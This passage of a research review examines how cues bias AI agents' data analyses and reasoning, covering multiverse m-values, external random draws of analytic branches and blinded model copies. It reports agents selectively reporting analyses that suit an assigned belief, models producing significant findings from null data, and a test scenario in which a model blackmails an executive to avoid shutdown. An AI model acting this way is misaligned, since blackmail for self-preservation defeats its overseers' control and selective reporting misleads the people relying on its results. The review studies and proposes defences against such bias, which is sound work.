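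The gap also appeared with a different agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, and when every agent had to report the effect of the share of immigrants living in a country on one combined score of support for welfare. This requirement removed two of the seven kinds of choice. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, also fixed the quantity in advance and found that a stated belief on its own shifted conclusions only modestly. The shift may have been smaller because their agents did not have to work through ten rounds with a reminder of the belief at the start of each.

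### From the first round to the final choice

Human studies of this kind normally record only what each team reports. The agents' logs show when the two groups parted. In round 1, agents with opposite beliefs obtained nearly the same average results on all four questions. The gap then widened over the following rounds, and it was wider again among the analyses that the agents chose to report. With G₁ for the gap in round 1, G₁₀ for the gap in round 10 and G for the gap between the reported analyses:

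G = G₁ + (G₁₀ − G₁) + (G − G₁₀)

Miao and colleagues attribute G₁₀ − G₁ to exploration (which analyses the agents went on to try) and G − G₁₀ to selection (which one they picked at the end). Both contributed substantially on every question.

Exploration corresponds to listing the options at a choice point, and selection to picking one. The agents listed 100 branches here, far more than any reader would ask for, but the belief influenced both which branches they listed and which one they picked.

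The gap was near zero in round 1, when the agents had read their belief and the first reminder but had not yet seen any results. The belief began to matter once an agent had estimates to react to, which is a reason to settle the alternatives before anyone estimates them. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes a later system in which one agent fixes the whole grid of alternative analyses before any agent runs one.

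In two excerpts from the logs, an agent opposed to immigration and an agent in favour of it ran almost the same simple regression on the pooled data, and both got small, mostly negative estimates. The agent opposed to immigration took them as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The agent in favour suspected confounding, because countries with many immigrants may differ from others in ways that also affect attitudes to welfare. It decided to add fixed effects for country and survey wave to compare each country with itself over time.

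A statistician could defend both responses, and fixed effects are a standard remedy for this problem. They also tended to work against the result favored by the agent that added them, since country fixed effects reduced the odds of a positive estimate by about a quarter across all the logged analyses on immigration. The belief seems to have affected whether each agent accepted its first estimate or kept looking. This kind of uneven checking can bias a chain of thought after it has chosen a branch. Someone who read only the second agent's notes would think it was a careful analyst. One pair of excerpts cannot establish how often this happened, but it fits the way the gap grew.

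Agents did make other choices that favoured their beliefs. An analyst can measure immigration as a stock, the share of residents born abroad, or as a flow, the rate of arrival. After adjustment for other choices, using a stock multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 0.11, and using a flow multiplied them by 5.3. Compared with anti-immigration agents, pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using a flow and 0.62 times the odds of using a stock. Across all the choices, the correlation between how much pro-immigration agents favoured an option and how positive its results were on average was 0.72.

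The choices also largely determined the answer. A statistical classifier given a description of an analysis, without its result, could predict whether the estimate was positive with an AUROC of 0.92. An analyst who wants a particular sign therefore has a good chance of getting it by choosing among well-known methods, without falsifying anything.

### What the reviewers passed

The AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reported analyses, or 86%, and did not pass significantly more from one side than the other on any question. Each analysis in a random sample of 40 then went to three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields. They didn't know which belief lay behind an analysis, or that an AI agent had produced it. For 31 of the 40 analyses, at least two of the three reviewers gave a pass.

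An analysis passed if a competent researcher could defend it as one reasonable way to answer the question. That is a fairly low standard, and the analyses had already been repaired before the reviewers saw them. The reviewers also often disagreed about individual analyses. Agreement among the humans was 0.30 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of 40 analyses, but two reviewers who each passed four out of five at random would match on about 27. The pass rates are therefore decent evidence that most of the analyses looked respectable, but weak evidence that any particular one was sound.

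Both the AI and human reviewers read a structured summary of a single analysis, about as detailed as a published paper. The choice of immigrant flows over immigrant stocks looks harmless in such a summary. A reviewer would need the other 99 analyses to see that an agent had tried both and kept the one that suited it, so stricter reviewers would not have solved the main problem.

### Placing a report among its alternatives

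Miao and colleagues turn the log into a measure they call the m-value, short for multiverse value. Let t₀ be the reported result, such as an estimate or a Z-statistic. Let Π be a probability distribution over acceptable analyses of the same data, and let T be the result of an analysis drawn at random from Π. Then:

m(t₀; Π) = 2 · min{ P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀) }

The formula doubles the smaller tail of the distribution at the reported result, as in a two-sided p-value. But an m-value measures how often other acceptable analyses of the same data would give a result this extreme, whereas a p-value measures how often the same analysis would do so on new data if there were no real effect.

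Suppose a log contains 1,000 acceptable analyses and a paper reports a Z-statistic of 2.5. If 20 of the logged analyses reach 2.5 or more, the smaller tail is 0.02 and m is twice that, or 0.04. The paper's result is then among the most extreme 4% of the alternatives. A result in the middle of the log would have an m-value of 1. If researchers reported analyses drawn at random from Π, their m-values would spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 5% of them would fall below 0.05.

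Π has always been hard to obtain because people rarely record the analyses they try and discard. The proposed solution, Agentic Bootstrap, resamples analyses and is named after a statistical method that resamples data. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents in favour of immigration, 20 against it and 20 with no stated view. The agents produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed the AI review. About 71% of those gave a negative estimate. The central 95% of Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same survey can support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The central 95% of estimated effects covered a range of 0.040, while the average confidence interval of a single analysis was only 0.014 wide, so the usual margin of error left out most of the uncertainty.

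A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or 1.6 cents per analysis. The whole reference distribution cost about $100 and can be used for every claim about the question, whereas the human study it was built to evaluate needed dozens of research teams.

Miao and colleagues then computed m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. One analysis by a team opposed to immigration had a Z-statistic of −12.2, which is overwhelming by the usual standard, but its m-value was 0.03. Overall, 13.5% of the human analyses had m-values below 0.05, nearly three times the share expected from random draws. Among statistically significant analyses, 40% of the humans' had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. Miao and colleagues regard this as consistent with substantial selective reporting.

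The m-value detects reports at the edges of the distribution, so it can easily miss a milder bias. Two estimates that differ by 0.020, the average gap between agents with opposite beliefs, can both fall within a range of 0.040, so an agent could pick the result its belief favours and still receive an unremarkable m-value. The agent's log is more useful in that case, because a reader can compare the chosen analysis with the others the agent fitted.

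### Who decides which analyses count

An m-value depends on Π, which somebody has to declare. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, call this an important pitfall, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge it. In the example above, suppose the researchers add agents with a more extreme belief, which contribute 500 acceptable analyses, 70 of them with a Z-statistic of 2.5 or more. The tail now holds 90 of 1,500 analyses, or 0.06, and the m-value rises from 0.04 to 0.12. The paper and its data haven't changed, but the result no longer looks extreme. An author who builds the reference distribution for their own paper could exploit this.

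Using equal numbers of agents for, against and neutral is a reasonable convention, but the method doesn't require it. The instructions also shape the distribution. The agents had to fit ten analyses in every round and vary them in seven ways, so their logs presumably include many analyses tried only to meet the quota. A researcher who carefully chooses one specification is not drawing at random from such a log, and the m-values from an honest group of researchers need not be evenly spread.

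Agents may also not be a fair reference for people. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents did not use. *AI “Errors”* (2026) compared AI models with 164 human teams on the same research tasks and found that the AI models concentrated on a narrow set of analysis paths and that their results varied much less. On complex tasks, their estimates were also systematically shifted. If agents cover a narrower or different range of analyses than researchers do, ordinary human analyses will land in the tails even though nobody selected them for their results. The 13.5% is therefore weaker evidence of selective reporting than it first appears. The comparison with the agents' own significant analyses does not fix this, because the reference still comes from the agents.

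Miao and colleagues rebuilt the distribution with Codex and GPT-5.4. The new m-values ranked the human analyses in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.93, and the two versions agreed on whether an analysis fell below 0.05 in 93% of cases. This is some reassurance that the results don't depend heavily on the choice of model, but the two agents would share any habits common to language models. The 93% agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most analyses are far from the threshold. If each version flagged 13.5% of the analyses, disagreement on 7% would mean that about a quarter of those flagged by one version were not flagged by the other.

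Even with a perfect Π, a small m-value shows only that a result is unusual. If most analysts overlook an important confounder, the one who adjusts for it may get an unusual result and be right. Gunsilius and colleagues add that an m-value does not establish whether the data provide good evidence against the hypothesis of no effect. They propose correcting the p-value instead. With u for the reported p-value, they multiply it by:

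λ(u) = P(agent selects this analysis, given that its p-value is at most u) / P(agent selects this analysis)

In the paper's example, an agent has two analyses available and picks the first with a probability of one minus its p-value, so a lower p-value makes that choice more likely. If there is no real effect, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them in 9.75% of the cases where the agent picks it. The correction factor λ for a reported p-value of 0.05 is therefore 1.95, which raises the p-value to 0.0975. To estimate λ in practice, the researchers rerun the agent on random subsamples of the data and count how often it selects the same analysis when that analysis looks good and when it does not. On data about immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its own search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to select its analysis again when the result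 was significant.

This correction needs no declared distribution of alternatives, but it addresses a different problem. Every rerun uses the same prompt, including any belief it contains. If that belief makes the agent choose immigrant flows whatever the data look like, λ is 1 and the p-value doesn't change. The method also assumes that the agent chooses in a reasonably stable way and describes its own analysis accurately, which Gunsilius and colleagues call the "trust your agent" assumption.

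They also report that the latest models seem harder to steer with personas like those in the immigration experiment, which used models several months older. If that holds up, assigning beliefs to agents will become a less effective way to generate a wide range of analyses. Even then, the agents' choices might not be neutral. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked models for one compelling, defensible finding from simulated data with no real effects, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time.

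### Choices that no list contained

The prompt in the immigration experiment named seven kinds of choice for the agents to vary. Other choices could also affect a result, but the agents had no instruction to explore them, so an m-value based on their logs may understate the uncertainty. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that identifies the choices from finished analyses, without a list prepared in advance.

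They applied it to 204 analyses that Bertran and colleagues had collected from agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, together with scripts from 19 human teams. All of them examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The system uses language models for the judgments and proceeds as follows:

1. It divides each script into lines that carry out a decision and lines that do not, and links each decision to any sentence in the written report that describes it.
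2. It merges decisions that differ only in wording. Two decisions count as the same option if swapping one for the other would not change what the analysis did.
3. It groups options into choice points by asking whether one competent analyst could do both in a single script. If so, they belong to different choice points. If not, they are rival branches of the same one.
4. It passes doubtful cases to a person, with the relevant code attached.

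This produced 317 choice points with 777 options from 3,946 individual decisions. Bertran and colleagues had earlier sorted their agents' decisions into a fixed scheme of 21 categories. According to Balaji and colleagues, about a third of the 1,120 items sorted fitted none of them. Balaji and colleagues also compared their map with a shorter codebook of eleven decision points from the same project. The map recovered at least 91% of the eleven, but 60% of the choice points that the analyses reached most often had no counterpart in the codebook, including several that more than half of the analyses had faced. The open-ended approach identified, for example, code that suppresses all warnings, which few people would think to list as an analytic choice.

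Some of these details appear to matter. Balaji and colleagues estimated how much each choice helped predict whether an analysis found bias among referees. The method for estimating standard errors helped most, by a wide margin. Another leading predictor was how the analysis treated players with no skin-tone rating, which is a question of missing data, and the seven kinds of choice in the immigration experiment do not explicitly include missing data. These results are correlations, because nobody assigned the choices at random, and the model explained only about 29% of the variation in verdicts when tested on analyses not used to fit it.

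The written reports were an incomplete record of the choices. A reader with only the text could recover about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code and about 53% of those in the human teams' code. Between 7 and 9% of decisions were silent, meaning that they were in the script but never stated in the report. The last figure is uncertain, because it roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues used Claude Sonnet instead of Claude Opus to link the code to the text. Still, an agent's list of its own choices is clearly a poor substitute for its code. Data analysis has an advantage here over ordinary reasoning, which has no separate script to check the account against.

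When Balaji and colleagues repeated the grouping on identical input, the number of choice points in the map ranged from about 281 to 317. All 40 of the common choice points, those that more than ten analyses had reached in one version, appeared identically in another. Most of the variation came from rare choices, which a prepared list is also most likely to omit. Human raters found that some choice points combined two separate questions, such as which variables to include and how to transform them.

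Charting all 223 analyses cost $804, or about $3.60 each. That is roughly twice what Miao and colleagues paid for a complete run of 100 analyses, so organising the alternatives can cost more than generating them. Another limit is that code shows only what somebody did. If every agent drops players with no skin-tone rating, no script contains the alternative, and the map won't show that there was a choice. Scripts by human analysts could fill some of these gaps. Adding the 19 human teams changed the grouping of choices somewhat, but 19 scripts are too few to establish what the agents as a group overlook.

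## Letting an outside source of randomness pick the branch

The agents in the immigration experiment each logged a hundred analyses but still tended to report one that suited their assigned belief. External randomization replaces the model's choice of which analysis to report with a random draw that the cue can't influence. Clinical trials similarly assign patients to treatments at random, because a doctor choosing who gets the new drug might favour healthier patients without noticing.

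It would be simpler to tell the model to choose at random, but language models are very bad at this.

### Asking a model for a random choice

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, showed how bad at Google DeepMind, using a model as a security patrol. The prompt described four servers, A to D, and told the model to inspect exactly one. It also told the model to select each server with equal probability, so that an attacker watching the patrol could not exploit a pattern. The researchers sent this prompt in 1,024 independent calls. The attacker's best plan is to hit whichever server the model inspects least, so with p for the share of inspections each server gets:

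attack success = 1 − min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D)

A patrol that inspects each of the four servers 25% of the time limits the attacker to a 75% success rate, which is the best any patrol can do. The attacker would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, because each of those last two models inspected its least favoured server only about once in a thousand calls. Strong models could work out that equal shares were the right policy, but they didn't follow it.

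The order of the options also mattered. When the researchers asked for a random pick from "left, right, up, down, fire", the most common answer was "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front, the most common answer was "left" or "right", which were now in the middle. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, did not fix the problem. At extreme settings, the picks were still uneven and the models often failed to give a usable answer.

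Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, explain why temperature is too weak. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. Told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Asked to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. On some tasks of this kind, the leading answer was ahead of the runner-up by 14 units of log-odds. Temperature T divides that lead, so a 70/30 split would require:

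14 / T = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85, which gives T ≈ 16.5

OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2. Walking the model through a sampling algorithm step by step hardly helped either, because the algorithm starts from a random number and the model had to supply it. Yet when Jang and colleagues asked the same model to describe the distribution in a single call, its description was nearly exact.

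Instruction training seems to make this worse. In the open model OLMo-2, the average distance from the requested distribution (the share of probability on the wrong answers) rose from 0.24 before this training to 0.44 after it. This makes some sense, since instruction training mostly rewards a model for giving the one best answer.

Models also claim to choose randomly when they don't. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, made ten open-weight models choose between two people, such as a man and a woman, with nothing in the prompt to favour either. They asked each question twice, reversing the order of the options the second time. A model that chose at random, as it claimed, would choose the same person both times in about half the cases. On questions about who should get some advantage, Llama 3.1 70B chose the same person 89.8% of the time.

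Marcuzzi and colleagues had found the claims of randomness with a keyword search, a crude method, so they also told the models to answer randomly. Llama then favored women on the same questions by 72 percentage points, compared with 77 without the instruction. Some newer models came much closer to parity. Qwen3.6-35B was within about five points on four of the five sets of questions, though it still attributed toxic remarks to men 22 points more often than to women. Parity doesn't establish that a model chose randomly, because a model that always answers "A" also gets a perfect score once the order of the options is swapped. For someone checking a chain of thought, "I'll just pick one at random" may be worse than a bad reason, because it gives them nothing to check.

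Models can use a random number that somebody else supplies. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the prompt gave the number 0.6394 and a list of seven colours. Qwen3-32B multiplied the number by seven, got 4.48, and correctly picked the fifth colour. Models in this family with at least four billion parameters passed a statistical test for uniform picks when they used this method, but failed again when they had to choose the starting number themselves.

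### A seed the model writes for itself

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) proposes a way to do without the outside source. Its prompt tells the model to write a random string and then manipulate it to choose an option. The model decides how to do this, and it often adds up the characters' numerical codes and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of options. With three options and the string "K7m", the codes are 75, 55 and 109, the sum is 239, and the remainder is 2, which could stand for the third option.

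This works much better than asking the model directly. Misaki and Akiba measured the mismatch between the actual and requested frequencies over 100 picks, where 0 is a perfect match. For an even choice between rock, paper and scissors, DeepSeek-R1's mismatch fell from 0.106 to 0.005, compared with 0.003 for an ordinary random number generator. In matches of 100 games against ten bots designed to exploit patterns, the model roughly broke even.

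The string doesn't have to be perfectly random for this to work. If the characters are independent, Misaki and Akiba prove that the bias left after adding up n characters and taking the remainder for M options is at most:

(√(M − 1) / 2) · (2d₁) · (2d₂) · … · (2dₙ)

Here dᵢ is how far the remainders of character i are from uniform, on a scale from 0 to 1. With three options and a distance of 0.25 for every character, ten characters bring the bias below 0.1 percentage points.

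The method's weak point is independence. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, had six models write 1,000 strings each, with 16 characters per string, from the 95 printable characters. All six clearly favoured some characters. Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 used 68. Uneven character use alone doesn't ruin the method, as the formula shows, but Guo and colleagues also found that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly started its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". Eight fixed characters add only a constant to the sum, so half of a 16-character string would contribute no randomness. A model that takes a shortcut and uses only the first character would make the same choice every time. Misaki and Akiba acknowledge this kind of failure.

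Guo and colleagues' remedy is to have the model write two strings and compare them character by character, recording a 1 where the first string's character has the higher code and a 0 otherwise. A preference for certain characters then mostly cancels, because both strings share it:

P(1) = (1 − P(tie)) / 2

A model that used 29 characters equally often would tie 3.4% of the time and produce a 1 at 48.3% of positions, close to a fair coin. The method came closest to the target in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. But it relies on the two strings being independent, and the model writes the second with the first in view. The prompt includes an instruction to shuffle each string to reduce this problem, but the model also does the shuffling.

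A more basic drawback of using a self-written seed for an open choice in reasoning is that the model writes the string with the cue in its context. Under Misaki and Akiba's prompt, it also decides how to turn the string into a choice. It could settle on a conversion that happens to give the favoured branch, and its working would still look fine. There is no evidence that models do this, but neither paper tested whether a cue can influence the seed. An outside draw avoids this risk with almost no effort. Guo and colleagues object that calling an outside generator only hides the model's lack of a skill. That objection is fair when measuring what models can do, but the aim here is an impartial pick.

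### List, vet, draw, carry out

At a choice point, the procedure would go as follows:

1. The model lists the branches it could take, in enough detail to act on, before it works out where any of them leads.
2. A reviewer, who may be a person or a separate call to a model, accepts or rejects each branch and merges entries that amount to the same thing. The list is then final.
3. The program that runs the model draws a random number u between 0 and 1. With k branches on the list, it takes number ⌊k · u⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. It saves the list, the number and the result.
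4. The model carries out that branch and reports what it finds. A rule written beforehand covers branches that turn out to be impossible, for example by drawing again from the rest.

The reviewer should probably judge each branch separately instead of ranking them. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that models showed much stronger preferences when they compared two people than when they answered yes or no about each one. On the questions about advantages, Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no gap between men and women when it considered them one at a time. The gap was 24 points when it compared them without reasoning, and 77 points when it reasoned step by step first. These were choices between people, not methods, so the result may not carry over. But a model that lists its options, reasons about them and picks one is doing much the same thing as Llama did when the gap was 77 points.

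It also matters who makes the draw. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run their own code to get random numbers. The code usually set no seed, the starting value that determines a generator's output, and the environment apparently reset to the same seed every time, so separate calls kept returning the same result. Telling the model to seed from the clock helped, but Gemini 2.5 did not always do so, and calls made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a sampler that keeps its state between calls. For choice points, the surrounding program should make the draw itself, because a model that can call the generator once can also discard the first result and call it again.

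A log of random draws also lets readers treat a difference in results between two branches as evidence of the choice's effect. Without random draws, Balaji and colleagues could only report correlations between analysts' choices and their verdicts.

### The price in accuracy

A draw gives up whatever the model knows about which branch is best. Suppose three branches lead to a correct answer 90%, 70% and 40% of the time. A model that always picks the best one succeeds 90% of the time. A uniform draw averages:

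(90 + 70 + 40) / 3 = 66.7%

Picking the branch at random lowers accuracy by 23 points. If the reviewer removes the weakest branch, the average rises to 80% and the loss shrinks to 10 points, so vetting recovers more than half of the lost accuracy.

The loss grows with the number of choice points, so randomizing every step of a long calculation is a bad idea. If a task has five stages that must all succeed, and each offers these same branches, a model that always picks the best one succeeds 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Drawing from the vetted pair at each stage lowers this to 33%, and drawing from all three branches lowers it to 13%.

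If the cue sometimes diverts the model from the 90% branch to the 40% branch, each diversion lowers its expected accuracy by 50 points. The random draw, which averages 66.7%, would be more accurate than the model's own picks only if the cue diverted the model more than 47% of the time. Hints rarely have that much effect, so on accuracy alone, drawing from an unvetted menu is usually worse than letting the model choose when the branches differ this much.

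However, a choice between branches that differ this much is hardly open. If the branches instead succeed 72%, 70% and 68% of the time, drawing at random lowers the success rate by two points compared with always picking the best one, which the model probably couldn't identify anyway. The method sacrifices the least success when several branches are about equally defensible, which is also when a cue can most easily determine the choice without anyone noticing.

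Weighted draws are a compromise. With odds of 60%, 30% and 10% for the original three branches, the average success rate is 79%, and the weakest branch is still tried occasionally. A model can help set the weights, since models describe distributions much better than they sample from them. But when Jang and colleagues got near-perfect descriptions, the prompt had already stated the distribution. When GPT-4o had to estimate how Americans had answered survey questions, its description was off by 0.22 on average, though this was less than half the error from polling it one simulated person at a time. And if the model sees the cue when it sets the weights, the draw will reproduce the bias in those weights.

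When a task has no correct answer to score against, picking the branch at random makes the result arbitrary. A researcher who randomly drew one of the acceptable analyses of immigration and welfare would report a negative effect about seven times in ten and a positive one otherwise. Nobody could accuse the researcher of choosing the result, and by construction it would seldom have an extreme m-value, but it would be a poor summary of the evidence.

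Misaki and Akiba warn against using their method on questions with a single correct answer, and the same caution applies to an outside draw. A model can reasonably use a draw to choose a method for solving a mathematics problem, but using one to choose between candidate answers would just be guessing.

### Padded menus and poor branches

A uniform draw can still be biased if the list of options is biased. Suppose a cue favours a branch, and the model lists that branch, a slightly reworded version of it and one real alternative. The favoured branch then has a two-thirds chance of being picked instead of one half, even though the random number generator works correctly and the draw will look fair in the log. If the model leaves out the alternative, the favoured branch is always picked.

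Merging duplicates solves the simple cases, and Balaji and colleagues' swapping test for analysts' decisions would work here too. But two regressions with slightly different control variables aren't duplicates, and a menu with nine of them and one experiment is obviously lopsided, since the experiment gets only a tenth of the draws. One fix is to draw first between broad approaches and then between versions of the chosen approach, which would give the experiment half the draws. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a broad approach, and if the model decides this after seeing the cue, the cue can again skew the draw.

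A model's own picks also depend on irrelevant features of the list of options. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. Adding a third, plainly worse investment should not change how strongly a model prefers one of the original two over the other, but it did in every model, to varying degrees. When the options were identical, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on an index where 1 means no preference between the labels. Each choice was a single token with no reasoning, so this is only indirect evidence about chains of thought. A uniform draw at least removes these two effects, because a branch's position makes no difference and any two branches have equal odds whatever else is on the list.

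Choosing among branches with equal odds can cause more errors than the cue it is meant to counter. Suppose a model chooses a poor branch 10% of the time without a cue and 20% of the time with one. A uniform draw from three branches eliminates the cue's effect on the choice, but the model now takes the poor branch 33% of the time. If that branch gives a wrong answer in 80% of cases, it produces wrong answers in 8% of all runs without the cue, 16% with the cue and 27% with the draw.

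Whether a random draw is acceptable depends on what it is for. In hiring, a draw could decide whether the model calls a candidate too senior, a remark that depended on ethnicity and gender in Macar and colleagues' tests. The draw would treat all names alike, which would remove one source of discrimination, but any candidate could be called too senior for no good reason. The same tradeoff would make little sense on a medical question, where spreading errors evenly gains nothing.

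### The cue is still in the prompt

Even if the list of branches is fair and the branches are good, the model can still see the cue while it carries out the chosen branch. The random draw determines only the choice of branch, one of the three parts in the formula for how a cue enters a chain of thought. The invented numbers below show how often each of three branches leads to the answer a hint suggests.

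| Branch | Picked without hint | Picked with hint | Hinted answer without hint | Hinted answer with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| B | 40% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

When the model picks the branch itself, it gives the hinted answer 32% of the time without the hint and 53% with it, a difference of 21 points. When a uniform random draw picks the branch, the figures are 33% and 43%. The draw removes about half of the hint's effect, and the remaining 10 points come from how the model carries out the branch it gets.

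Running the model many times with the hint in view doesn't remove the hint's effect, and neither does averaging several estimates. In ordinary text generation, a program outside the network draws each token at random, but the model sets the odds for that draw, and the hint has already influenced them.

A majority vote can make a hint's influence worse. Suppose there are two possible answers and a hint raises the chance of one of them from 45% to 55% in each run. Over 101 independent runs, that answer wins the vote about 16% of the time without the hint and about 84% of the time with it, a difference of almost 70 points instead of ten.

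Another problem is that a draw has to happen at a definite moment. That suits a choice of statistical method or code library much better than the gradual nudging in Macar and colleagues' transplant experiment. Their résumé results show how small the individual steps can be. They list the remarks that most helped or hurt each candidate, and most of these changed the chance of an interview by less than three percentage points. The largest shift, 7.5 points, came from the bland observation that the question was whether to interview the candidate.

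If forty sentences each add half a point in favour of the hinted answer, for a total of 20, a draw that replaced two of them would directly remove one point. Drawing at all forty would require forty menus, most of them about trivial choices such as which fact to mention next. An early draw could have a larger effect on tasks where the chosen method determines much of what follows, but the transplant experiment gives little reason to expect this on exam questions with a professor's hint.

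### Whether an imposed branch would hold

The procedure also depends on a model sticking to a branch it did not choose. The most relevant evidence comes from Macar and colleagues, who used a scenario that other researchers had designed to test for blackmail. In the scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to reveal the affair.

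The researchers tried to change the outcome by inserting a sentence into the chain of thought, such as a doubt, an ethical concern or a suggestion to consider another approach. Some of these sentences were written by people, some by other models, and some came from the same model's reasoning in other runs. For comparison, they restarted the model several times from the same point and kept a continuation in which it expressed a similar thought on its own.

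Sentences from outside had small and unstable effects, with most changes in the blackmail rate close to zero. The model's own sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, 64.7% of the handwritten sentences immediately led to a visible change of plan, almost as many as the 67.4% for the model's own, but many of the changes that followed handwritten sentences evidently made no difference to how the chain ended. When Macar and colleagues removed sentences that set out a plan, those sentences tended to reappear in some form.

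A model given a randomly drawn method could acknowledge it, follow it for a paragraph and then switch to the one it would have picked itself. A reader who checked only that the reasoning began with the drawn method would miss this, so the log should also record which method produced the final answer.

There is reason to expect models to stick to a drawn branch better than they did to these sentences. "But I'm not sure" is vague and easy for a model to ignore, whereas a branch from a menu is a specific option that the model wrote for the task. The program can also deliver the branch as an instruction in the prompt, which models are trained to follow, instead of inserting it into their reasoning. The subject also matters, since only 9.2% of handwritten sentences had no immediate effect on the reasoning in mathematics problems, compared with 24.5% in the blackmail scenario.

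These are only reasons for optimism, because neither Macar and colleagues nor the researchers who studied random choice had an outside source pick a branch in a chain of thought. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give a model exam questions with and without a professor's hint, have it list its approaches, and assign it one at random. They would then count how often the final answer really came from the assigned approach, and check whether the hint affects the answer less than when the model chooses for itself.

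If the model turns out not to stick to imposed branches, a program could restart it from the choice point until it takes the drawn branch in its own words. A branch that the model takes 10% of the time would need ten attempts on average. If the cue has pushed that rate down to 2%, it would need fifty, so the branches that the cue suppresses would need the most attempts. The cue would also still be in the model's context during every attempt.

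## Asking a copy of the model that has not seen the cue

A model that follows a randomly drawn branch still has the cue in its context, so the cue can affect every step. A blinded copy is a fresh run of the same model without the cue in its context, so the cue can't influence its choices, including the many small choices of wording and emphasis that no list of alternatives could cover.

People can't choose to forget what they have learned, which is why hindsight bias is so persistent, but they can pretend not to know it fairly well. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and asked them to play as if they hadn't seen it. The pretenders matched genuine players in broad respects, such as the number of guesses they took. To decide fairly, a person must also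 recover the particular answer they would have given without the information.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested whether language models can work out by themselves how they would answer without the cue, and whether letting them ask a copy that has not seen it helps.

### Sixty-five decisions with and without race and gender

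The experiment used 65 short scenarios, each ending in a yes/no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. "Yes" was always the better outcome for that person. Combining each scenario with two genders and four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) gave 65 × 2 × 4 = 520 prompts. Another 65 left out race and gender and referred to the person as "they". The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and GPT-4.1, a much more capable one from OpenAI.

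The scenarios came from a 2023 dataset by Tamkin and colleagues, in which a language model had written the versions for different people. The versions often differed in more than the stated race or gender. For example, the model called some 60-year-old military recruits "elderly" and others "young". After Christian and Mazor deleted the word for race, the prompts in each set should have been identical, but in 91% of the sets they were not. A stray adjective could have revealed the cue in the redacted version, so they wrote one template per scenario and filled in the details.

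They measured each response in log-odds:

response = ln [ P(yes) / P(no) ]

Zero means that yes and no are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of a yes by about 2.7. The bias in a single case is the distance between the model's response with race and gender in the prompt and its response without them. This distance averaged 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. Starting from even odds, shifts of that size would raise the chance of a yes to 79% and 98%. But a large distance doesn't necessarily mean a different decision, because a move from 99% to 99.99% is a shift of 4.6 units and would change almost no decisions.

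Part of the bias followed a pattern. Both models favoured Black people, and Qwen also favoured women.

### Why instructions to ignore the cue failed

Christian and Mazor then tried three instructions and a method that put a redacted version of the scenario into the same conversation. The figures are average distances from the blinded response.

| What the model was told | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
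| Nothing extra | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only the redacted version above | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every method moved the models' responses further from their blinded responses, and asking the models directly to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. Yet the instructions mostly narrowed the gaps between groups. A gap can shrink while the distance from the blinded response grows. Suppose the blinded response is 0, and the model gives a man +1 and a woman −1. The gap is 2 and the average distance is 1. If an instruction moves the responses to +4.5 and +4, the gap shrinks to 0.5 but the average distance grows to 4.25.

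Something like this seems to have happened. Qwen was already more likely to say yes when the prompt included race and gender, and stayed that way under all three instructions. GPT-4.1 also became more likely to say yes when told to ignore them. An audit that only compared groups would show an improvement, even though the model was now applying a different standard to everyone.

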